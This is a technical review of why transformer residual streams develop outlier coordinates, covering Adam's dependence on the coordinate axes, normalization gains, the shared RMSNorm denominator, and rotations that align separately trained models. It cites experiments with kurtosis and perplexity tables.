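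The two-parameter loss L(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²) has gradient (100, 1) at the point (1, 1). On Adam's first step, the bias-corrected m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so dividing m by √v leaves only the signs. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam therefore subtracts 0.01 from both parameters. If the axes are rotated by 45°, the gradient becomes about (70.0, 71.4), and Adam again subtracts 0.01 from each coordinate. In the original axes, this second step changes only a.

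| Optimizer | After one step on the original axes | After one step on the rotated axes, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0.99) | (0, 0.99) |
| Adam | (0.99, 0.99) | (0.986, 1) |

On the original axes, Adam moves b as far as a, although the gradient for b is 100 times smaller. On the rotated axes, the two gradients are nearly equal, so Adam evens out only a small difference, and b does not move.

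Singh demonstrated the same effect in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. He copied the model and rotated the query and key matrices of each attention head together, which left the copy's outputs unchanged. He then trained both versions on the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of two copies whose weights differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD, or with an Adam variant that uses one v for all parameters, the two versions differed by no more than rounding error would explain. Singh rotated coordinates in the attention heads rather than the residual stream, but Adam treats both the same way.

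### Training without Adam

One test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. When a transformer with 12 million parameters was trained on simple children's stories, its excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't just that it had learned less.

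Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also changed the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Ordinary softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere, and it usually puts it on the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. Every model in this table uses their softmax:

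| Optimizer | Normalization | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | 244.7 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, separate gains | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, separate gains | 380.9 | 26.7 |
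| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first three rows are consistent with Elhage and colleagues' result. Removing everything axis-dependent from the normalization lowered kurtosis by about 40% but left it very high.

The next three rows help separate the effects of Adam's two running averages. RMSProp uses only the average of squared gradients, and it produced large outliers. SGD with momentum uses only the average of gradients, and its kurtosis was 5.0. Dividing by √v therefore seems to matter most. Both SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. Plain SGD still predicted text much worse, but SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam.

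None of the SGD runs in the table used LayerNorm. They show what happens when neither the architecture nor the optimizer has preferred axes, but not whether LayerNorm could produce outliers under SGD.

### Adam in rotated coordinates

OrthoAdam, the optimizer in the last three rows, is Kaul and colleagues' attempt to combine Adam's speed with SGD's lack of outliers. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each weight matrix or other parameter array and keeps it fixed. Each step then has four parts:

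1. Compute the gradient g as usual and rotate it to Qg.
2. Update the running averages m and v from Qg.
3. Compute Adam's step, m/(√v + ε), in the rotated coordinates.
4. Rotate the step back with Qᵀ and apply it to the weights.

OrthoAdam doesn't change the model. It still favours certain axes, but they are random and differ between weight matrices, much as in Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations.

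In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the new softmax together lowered the kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on later tokens. Perplexity was 13.3, against 13.4 for ordinary training. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights as 4-bit numbers with a basic method, perplexity rose to 3,577.7 for the ordinary model but only to 13.6 for the new one.

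In the same paper, outliers returned with OrthoAdam when the model had LayerNorm or an RMSNorm with a separate gain for each coordinate. This makes it less likely that Adam alone causes the outliers. Separate gains can bring them back even when the weight matrices no longer share Adam's preferred axes.

Outliers also returned with the ordinary softmax, which is more surprising. These are the mean kurtosis values for longer training runs with 130 million parameters and a single gain in each normalization layer:

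| Optimizer and softmax | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam, new | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, new | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam made no difference until the softmax was changed too. The rotation argument doesn't explain this, because softmax acts on attention scores, which stay the same when the stream rotates, so it shouldn't be able to single out a coordinate of the stream. Kaul and colleagues describe first-token attention and outlier coordinates as separate phenomena with separate causes, but in these models the two clearly interact. The further mechanism that Elhage and colleagues allowed for may be involved.

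Other evidence suggests separate gains do not always bring outliers back. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates and updates the rotation during training. In a LayerNorm model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. These values aren't comparable with Kaul and colleagues' because He and colleagues average each coordinate over many tokens first, so their scale starts at 1. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that scale each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer which Singh shows is rotation-equivariant, also avoids that kind of scaling.

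Only some rotations of the coordinates make Adam work less well. Maes and colleagues found that randomly rotating all the parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16%, but rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm. Rotating the residual stream changes the matrices that read from it in this second way, and it never mixes weights from different layers. This may be why Elhage and colleagues saw no loss in performance from their rotations.

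### How a coordinate grows large

Adam's dependence on the axes doesn't explain why a few coordinates become enormous. Kaul and colleagues propose that the growth starts with weights whose average squared gradient, v, is unusually small. Adam divides by √v, so these weights take disproportionately large steps, especially early in training, when the running averages are still unreliable. If these weights write to one coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate grows.

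In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, the MLP output weights for outlier coordinates were unusually large and had unusually small values of v. This is only a correlation, and the outliers could be causing the small values of v. Once a coordinate makes up most of a vector's length, increasing it further barely changes the normalized vector, so its gradient shrinks.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the most extreme outliers, which occur mainly on one token, often the first. They compared how strongly training pushes the weights behind these outliers to grow with how strongly weight decay shrinks them. In a Pythia model, the relative push from the raw gradients was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's division by √v, the push exceeded the decay. Raw gradients alone would therefore have let these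 coordinates shrink under weight decay, and Adam's rescaling kept them large.

That rescaling doesn't determine which large coordinates stay large. McClendon and colleagues found that some later collapsed even though they had been pushed about as strongly as those that stayed large, and they could not explain the difference.

The largest coordinates also vary from run to run. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, had none of their top three coordinates in common. In one of them, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. This variation between runs would be expected whether the preference for the axes came from Adam or LayerNorm. Both favour the coordinate axes as a set, but neither favours one axis over another at the start, so which coordinates become largest depends on chance.

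### What kurtosis can miss

The shared-rotation model shows why a kurtosis near 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3 along its own coordinates but large outliers along another set of axes. The values near 3 for SGD and OrthoAdam likewise rule out large outliers along the standard axes, but not other kinds of alignment.

Kurtosis can also miss alignment along the standard axes. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is always four times the typical size and the rest look Gaussian, kurtosis rises only from 3 to about 3.1. A vector made up of equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, even though each coordinate could represent a separate yes-or-no feature.

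A high value proves that the axes are special, but not that individual coordinates have meanings. Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and suspect that these outliers are a by-product of the optimizer and represent nothing in the text.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used a test that doesn't rely on kurtosis. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of language models and matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other. On sentences they had held out from the matching, the average correlation was 0.27. After a random rotation of one model's coordinates, it was 0.25. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. Individual coordinates also tracked linguistic features, such as whether a sentence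 was grammatical, slightly better before rotation than after it.

Outlier coordinates could account for part of the difference, because a random rotation mixes them into every other coordinate. But correlation ignores a coordinate's scale, so an outlier's size alone doesn't improve its match on the original axes. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and that rotation did considerably better than the original axes. They therefore describe the axes of language models as "partially canonical".

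## How do gains and the shared denominator shape outlier coordinates?

Normalization can enlarge outlier coordinates even if Adam places them on the axes. Each coordinate has its own gain, which can amplify or shrink an outlier. Normalization also divides every coordinate by the same denominator, so one very large coordinate shrinks the rest. Several groups have reduced outliers by changing the gains or removing the denominator, though most of their experiments also changed something else.

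### Gains as amplifiers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the older explanation in *Outlier Suppression*, where they called the LayerNorm gain a "sinful amplifier" of outliers. They studied post-norm models such as BERT. In a BERT model for classifying sentiment, the gains and LayerNorm's outputs had extreme values at the same coordinates, such as coordinate 308. The biases explained little, since they ranged only from 0 to 3 while the outputs reached about −60.

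Wei and colleagues moved the gain out of each LayerNorm and into the next weight matrix. In a post-norm model, the gain must also be applied on the residual connection, because that connection carries LayerNorm's output. Moving the gain made the activations easier to store in a few bits. With 6-bit storage, the cosine similarity between stored and exact vectors across 12 LayerNorms rose from a range of 93.3% to 98.6% to a range of 98.7% to 99.4%.

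Gains enlarge the outliers measured after the gain, but this doesn't show that gains cause them. Weaker outliers remained without the gain, and a large gain at the same coordinate could just as easily be a result of the outlier as its cause.

### Outliers without gains

He and colleagues tested the explanation by training models with simpler normalization layers. Each model had 130 million parameters and was trained with AdamW, the common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Three were pre-norm models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm without gains, and a fourth was a post-norm model with LayerNorm. All four developed outliers, and the model without gains had the highest kurtosis. Separate gains therefore can't be necessary for outliers, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found for a single gain.

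They then removed the normalization layers that read the stream. Transformers usually train worse without them, so the replacement, called the Outlier Protected block, compensates in three ways:

1. It multiplies each block's output by a small number β, roughly 1/√depth, before adding it to the stream.
2. It normalizes the queries and keys inside each attention head, which keeps the attention scores from growing until each token attends to only one other.
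3. It can multiply the MLP's input by a constant α to keep it at a suitable size.

The whole layer is then

u = x + β · Attention(x)

x′ = u + β · MLP(αu).

Blocks in the Outlier Protected models no longer divide the stream by its length. These models matched LayerNorm models in perplexity, with 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both at 320 million and 13.9 for both at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one layer of the LayerNorm model but reached only about 20 in the Outlier Protected model. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis across layers was over 600 with normalization and under 10 without it, at the same loss.

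He et al. describe the reduction in kurtosis as up to four orders of magnitude. Their version of kurtosis ranges from 1 to d, so with d = 2,048, two values can't differ by a factor of 10,000. The plots extend down to 0.01, so they presumably show kurtosis minus 1, which inflates ratios between small values. The peaks are a fairer comparison, and they sometimes differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

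### How much of the reduction comes from removing the norms?

The Outlier Protected block changes several things at once. The extended version of the paper, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), tests them separately in models with 130 million parameters. "Input norms" are the RMSNorms applied to what a block reads from the stream. The last column gives the peak during training at the second layer, as a mean and standard deviation over three random seeds.

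| Input norms | Outputs scaled by β | Queries and keys normalized | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | no | no | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| all | yes | no | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| all | yes | yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| attention only | yes | yes | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| attention values only | yes | yes | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| queries and keys only | yes | yes | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| queries and keys only | yes | no | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| none (Outlier Protected) | yes | yes | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

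Kurtosis fell from 131.8 to 12.7 with every input norm still in place. Removing those norms lowered it only to 4.3, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds in the model that kept them. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from smaller block outputs and normalized queries and keys. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) supports the role of query and key normalization, which lowered the paper's index of fixed-coordinate outliers from 28.3 to 6.8 in a 290-million-parameter model.

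Two other experiments isolate the effect of normalization better. In the first, He and colleagues took a model built from Outlier Protected blocks and put one LayerNorm back, just before the unembedding. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks, nearest to the LayerNorm, and hardly changed in earlier ones. The increase was much smaller than in a fully normalized model.

The second experiment used small residual networks of MLP layers, without attention, trained to classify images. The networks differed in architecture only in whether they had normalization, and each was trained with either Adam or SGD. Normalization raised kurtosis under both optimizers, and Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD with or without normalization. The peak values were only around 40, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to language models.

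The two causes also both contribute to outliers in language models. Switching from Adam to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in He and colleagues' LayerNorm model, and from 12.0 to 1.2 in an Outlier Protected model of the same size. The minimum is 1, so the Outlier Protected model trained with SOAP had almost no outliers.

### What happens when Adam is mostly gone?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that replacing Adam isn't enough when the model keeps its separate gains, although it should remove most of the effect if Adam supplies the axes. They made three changes to a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters.

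They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weight matrices. Muon smooths the gradient over several steps, takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the resulting matrix G, and updates the weights by a multiple of UVᵀ. Rotating the gradients by Q changes G to QG = (QU)ΣVᵀ and the update to the same multiple of QUVᵀ. This is the original update rotated by Q, so Muon has no preferred axes.

Their second change was to use RMSNorm with a single gain for the whole vector, γx/‖x‖. The third concerned the embedding and unembedding matrices, which Park and colleagues trained with Adam because running Muon on them slowed training by a further 6%. To keep Adam's axes from entering the residual stream through these matrices, they added a learned d × d matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. Both can be merged into the embedding and unembedding after training.

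The table gives excess kurtosis, which is about 0 for random directions, and perplexity before any compression. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Optimizer | Gains | Embedding matrices added | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | separate | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | separate | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon throughout | separate | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
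| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | separate | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Changing the optimizer for everything except the embeddings lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Also replacing the separate gains with a single gain lowered it by a further factor of 24. This second change had an even larger effect in the models with the added embedding matrices, where kurtosis fell from 703.23 to 0.04. Only the gains differ within each of these pairs, which is good evidence that separate gains can sustain outliers when most of the weights train without Adam.

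The table has no row for Adam with a single gain, but Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues both trained such models and found large outliers. A single gain alone therefore isn't enough to prevent large outliers, and neither is Muon alone. The table also lacks a row for Muon throughout with a single gain, which would be useful. According to the rotation argument, that model should have an excess kurtosis near 0 even without the added embedding matrices.

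He and colleagues found that RMSNorm without gains does not prevent outliers when the model is trained with Adam, although Park and colleagues cite them as having shown that it prevents outliers. The models in which He and colleagues found low kurtosis with gain-free RMSNorm used SOAP or a close relative of Shampoo, another optimizer that works in rotated coordinates.

With the full recipe, kurtosis also stayed low throughout a longer run of one trillion tokens. With 4-bit weights and activations, Park and colleagues' model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model they trained with Adam. They tried only one model size.

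### How one coordinate shrinks the others

The denominator is the same for every coordinate, while the gains can differ between coordinates. Suppose a vector has 100 coordinates, of which 99 have size 1 and the last has size A. RMSNorm divides all of them by √((99 + A²)/100).

| A | Root mean square | Each ordinary coordinate after division | Outlier after division | Outlier after a gain of 0.006 |
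|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 7.09 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 9.49 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.06 |

Raising A from 1 to 30 reduces every ordinary coordinate to about a third of its former size, although none of them has changed in the stream. In general, if E is the sum of the squares of the ordinary coordinates, adding an outlier of size A multiplies each of them by

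√( E / (E + A²) ) = (1 + A²/E)^(−1/2).

For A = 30 and E = 99, this factor is 0.31. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same factor in video-generating models for RMSNorm and, approximately, for LayerNorm.

The whole output has length √100 = 10 in every row, because the outlier's contribution to the squared length rises by as much as the ordinary coordinates' contribution falls. The next block receives a smaller input only if something shrinks the outlier after the division, as a small gain at that coordinate does. With a gain of 0.006 at the outlier and 1 elsewhere, the output has length 3.15 when A is 30 and 0.99 when A is 100.

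Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found this pattern in trained models. They studied coordinates that are large on nearly every token, which they call residual sinks. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, coordinate 304 was such a sink. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. They call the mechanism outlier-driven rescaling, and they prove a bound that matches the example. If the outlier makes up a fraction r of the vector's length, its gain is at most ε times the largest gain G, and ‖·‖ᵣₘₛ is the root mean square, then

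‖output‖ᵣₘₛ ≤ G √( 1 − r² + ε²r² ).

The bound falls as r grows if ε is below 1. Without a small gain (ε = 1), the bound stays at G no matter how large the outlier becomes.

These gains show the opposite pattern from BERT, where Wei and colleagues found the largest gains at the outliers. The position of the norm may explain the difference. A post-norm gain multiplies the residual stream itself, so a large gain helps produce a large coordinate in the stream. A pre-norm gain multiplies only the copy passed to a block, so a small gain can shrink an outlier in that copy while leaving it in the stream.

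A large column in the next weight matrix could in principle compensate for a tiny gain, but it would have to be 250 times its usual size to cancel a gain of 0.004.

In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that outliers appeared early, mostly in the layers that read from the residual stream. Ordinary coordinates had values centred on zero, but the outlier coordinates they examined closely had means far from zero and a typical spread. This fits the rescaling account, because a nearly constant coordinate carries little information about the token but adds a nearly constant amount to the denominator.

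That constant also preserves information about the scale of the other coordinates, which RMSNorm would otherwise discard. If the outlier in the example stays at 30 while the other 99 coordinates double, their normalized values rise from 0.32 to 0.56. Without the outlier, doubling them would not change their normalized values. The construction in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* uses an added coordinate in much the same way. Neither example shows whether trained models benefit from this.

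### Do models need their outliers?

Qiu and colleagues looked for an answer by suppressing outliers during training. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. Some had gated attention, in which a learned factor scales the attention output. Gating reduces the need to direct attention to the first token, and that token's extreme activations shrink.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
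|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| ordinary | clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| ordinary | clip at 100 or at 10 | training diverged | – |
| ordinary | Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated | clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping resets any value in the residual stream that exceeds a threshold to that threshold. Training failed at a threshold of 100 with ordinary attention, but with gated attention a threshold of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The failures therefore have more to do with the extreme activations on a few tokens than with the coordinates that are large on all tokens. Qiu and colleagues take the 0.003 increase as a sign that residual sinks matter too, but they don't report how much the loss varies between random seeds, and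 an increase that small could be noise.

A model with Dynamic Tanh, which treats each coordinate separately and so has no shared denominator, had small outliers and a much higher loss. This fits the idea that models use outliers to rescale their inputs. But the model trained successfully only at about a ninth of the baseline's learning rate. He and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce outliers by themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the denominator's effect.

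PreAffine gives clearer evidence. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalization, computing RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x). If a large value in the stream is useful mainly because it enlarges the denominator, a large entry of λ should work just as well. In the 2-billion-parameter model, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 with no loss in performance. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, λ grew to 7.19 at coordinate 1326, recreating the outlier inside the normalization layer, where it could affect the denominator. The ordinary gain at that coordinate fell to 0.06, which shrank the outlier again after the division.

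GatedNorm makes the rescaling explicit. It takes the output y of RMSNorm and computes

y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid( W_up swish( W_down y ) ),

where swish is a smooth activation function and W_down reduces the vector to, say, 16 numbers. The sigmoid yields a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. With GatedNorm, the most extreme gain in the 24.6-billion-parameter model was 0.73 instead of 0.004. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 54.79.

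Part of that improvement may come from the gate's extra flexibility rather than from rescaling. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that produces a single factor for the whole vector. It reduced residual sinks about as much, but the loss stayed close to the baseline's. Because a single factor can only rescale the vector, this gate is the better test of their hypothesis that outliers serve to rescale, and the result supports it.

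Neither PreAffine nor GatedNorm removes the dependence on the coordinate axes. The next weight matrix can absorb an ordinary gain, but not PreAffine's λ, which acts before the division, or GatedNorm's separate factors, which change with the input. Models with these methods have smaller outliers than the standard design, but their architecture depends more on the axes.

### A large direction, on or off the axes

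The rescaling itself does not depend on the axes, because the denominator depends only on the vector's length. A component of size 30 shrinks everything perpendicular to it by the same factor whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread evenly across all of them. If this rescaling makes a large component useful, it does so equally in every direction.

An identity that He and colleagues derive helps to separate a large direction from a large coordinate. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that its squared entries average 1. Write K for their version of kurtosis. Then

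n²d · K + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ_{α,β} (x_α · x_β)².

The right-hand side contains only inner products between tokens, which rotation doesn't change. It is large when the tokens' vectors concentrate along a few directions. The first term on the left measures how unequal the coordinates are in size, and the second measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. Rotating the stream moves some of the total from one term to the other.

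For example, suppose two tokens both have the vector (√2, 0). The right-hand side is 16, and since K = 2, the first term on the left accounts for all of it. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (1, 1). The right-hand side is still 16, but K is now 1, so each term on the left contributes 8. The two tokens still point in the same direction as each other, but neither has an outlier coordinate.

He et al. measured these quantities in models with gain-free RMSNorm. Models trained with SOAP or the Shampoo-like optimizer had low kurtosis, but their token representations were more alike than those in the models trained with Adam. As the identity implies, the difference appeared as correlation between coordinates. The residual stream was still concentrated along a few directions, but these no longer lined up with the axes.

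These findings may be reconciled if the shared denominator favours large activations along some direction, while the optimizer and the gains influence whether that direction is an axis. Adam favours the axes because it scales each weight's update separately. Separate gains also favour them, because one small gain can shrink the activation along an axis for every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input. To suppress a direction between the axes, training has to remove it from each of those matrices. If both the optimizer and the gains treat all directions alike, a large activation can still form along some direction, but that direction should rarely align with an axis.

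The experiments establish only parts of this account. Outliers form under Adam without separate gains, and in Park and colleagues' models separate gains sustained them under Muon. Measurements by He and colleagues show that low kurtosis can coexist with a concentrated stream, but they showed this only in models with 130 million parameters. The claim that the denominator *causes* the concentration is an inference. In the step-by-step comparison, the similarity between tokens fell from 0.72 to 0.24 with all the input norms still in place, and removing them lowered it only to 0.17. Qiu and colleagues' interventions show that training can use an outlier for rescaling, but do not explain why rescaling helps.

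The idea that gains offer a convenient way to mute an axis is also an inference, and one result fits it poorly. He and colleagues' LayerNorm model trained with SOAP had separate gains but only mild outliers. That model was less than a tenth the size of Park and colleagues' models and was trained on far fewer tokens, so its gains may have had less time to take effect.

Park and colleagues' outlier-free model could be used to test the account. Its attention still concentrates on the first tokens, as in ordinary models, but the large values in its queries and keys are spread over many coordinates. The stream may likewise be large along a direction that is spread over many coordinates. The checkpoints are public, so someone could look for the direction along which the stream is largest, shrink the stream along it, and measure how much the loss rises. If the denominator favours a large direction,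 such a direction should exist, and shrinking the stream along it should hurt the model much as clipping outliers hurts an ordinary one.

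## Do separately trained models differ by a rotation?

Transformers trained from different random weights have activations that differ approximately by a rotation. They tend to put similar information in the residual stream along different directions, and a single rotation lines up much of it. This is consistent with the rotation theorem, because every rotated copy of a model computes the same function. But each model also has a few outlier coordinates, which a purely random rotation would have spread across all the axes.

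### Fitting the best rotation

Suppose two models of the same width process the same tokens. Let aₜ and bₜ be their residual-stream vectors at token t, after subtracting each model's average vector. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that brings the second set as close as possible to the first:

R = argmin Σₜ ‖Rbₜ − aₜ‖²,  subject to RᵀR = I.

R preserves lengths, so minimizing this error is the same as maximizing Σₜ aₜ·Rbₜ. Let C = Σₜ aₜbₜᵀ, and let C = USVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries sᵢ ≥ 0. The sum to maximize is then Σᵢ sᵢZᵢᵢ, where Z = UᵀRV. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when Z = I. The solution is therefore

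R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose the first model has the vectors ±(0, 2) and ±(−1, 0), and the second has the corresponding vectors ±(2, 0) and ±(0, 1). Then C has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R is a 90° rotation that maps the second model's vectors exactly onto the first's.

The formula returns some R for any data, including pure noise, so to show that a rotation relates two models, we need to check what R carries over from one model to the other.

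### From a toy model to Pythia-70m

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between models trained from different random seeds. The smaller models were two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. Five of them shared a frozen embedding and unembedding, and another five shared no trained weights. The larger ones were nine Pythia-70m language models.

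McCann then trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. Its encoder estimates how strongly each of many features is present in a vector, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions. An explained variance of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always predicting the average.

| | Toy, shared embeddings | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
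|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | below 0 inside the model | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of R from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

One of McCann's controls weakens this recovery result. In the toy models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score therefore mainly shows that the rotation matched the overall shape of the two activation distributions, and is only weak evidence that it matched individual features.

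A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterward. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. The rotation therefore makes the features match substantially better, but these correlations are well short of what would support McCann's conclusion that feature dictionaries are universal up to rotation.

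Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was over 0.9. If the models' axes were randomly rotated, the best match among a few thousand features should have a cosine below 0.2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even two autoencoders trained on the same model and data shared only 30% of their features in an experiment on Llama-3-8B. McCann says that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but this doesn't explain the result, because both halves of an autoencoder work in the same coordinates. The decoders may align because the autoencoders started from the same random weights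 and the decoders changed little during training.

### How random are the rotations?

The distances in the table come from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

where tr R, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to 0, so its distance from the identity is about √(2d). McCann also found that the eigenvalues of the Pythia rotations were spread around the unit circle just as those of random rotations are.

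Neither test can distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the axes. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place has a trace of 0 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. The distance from R to the nearest reordering is a better test. It was 29.6, only 7% less than the distance to the identity, and McCann attributes that gap to the search for the nearest reordering, which picks out R's largest entries. The axes of two Pythia models therefore don't correspond one to one.

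The randomness of R may also come partly from the fitting. In directions where the activations hardly vary, the data barely constrain R, so it is mostly determined by noise. Fitting R between two sets of unrelated noise would also give a random-looking result.

### Does a rotated direction still work?

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann built three from one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to the other models without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure covers only how much the output changed, not whether it changed in the opposite direction.

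In the toy models with shared embeddings, a vector for bracket depth worked equally well in every model, presumably because the shared unembedding fixes that direction. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but did not measure how well this works in Pythia.

In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors translated between models by Procrustes had faithfulness scores within 5.6 points of those for vectors built in the target model. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, ran a more demanding test on models each trained on a single language. They fitted a rotation at each layer using translated sentences. They then took the English model's vector for a country from a prompt about its capital, rotated it, and substituted it for a different country's vector in another model.

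In 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language, this made the English model's answer more likely. Vectors from the target model itself succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases. Random vectors with matching statistics succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance, and unrotated English vectors did worse. The test counts any increase in the answer's probability, so it doesn't show that the model would have given that answer.

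Zhou and colleagues also compared rotations with less restricted maps. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% after an unrestricted linear map with a bias. But the linear map had a lower squared error, 0.439 compared with 0.689 for the rotation. The models' activations therefore differ by more than a rotation, although the rotation preserved the angles that matter for finding translations.

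### Averaging two models

If two models differ by a rotation, averaging their weights should fail until someone aligns them. In an extreme case, rotating a copy of a model by −I reverses the sign of every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The copy behaves identically to the original, but averaging the two sets all those weights to zero.

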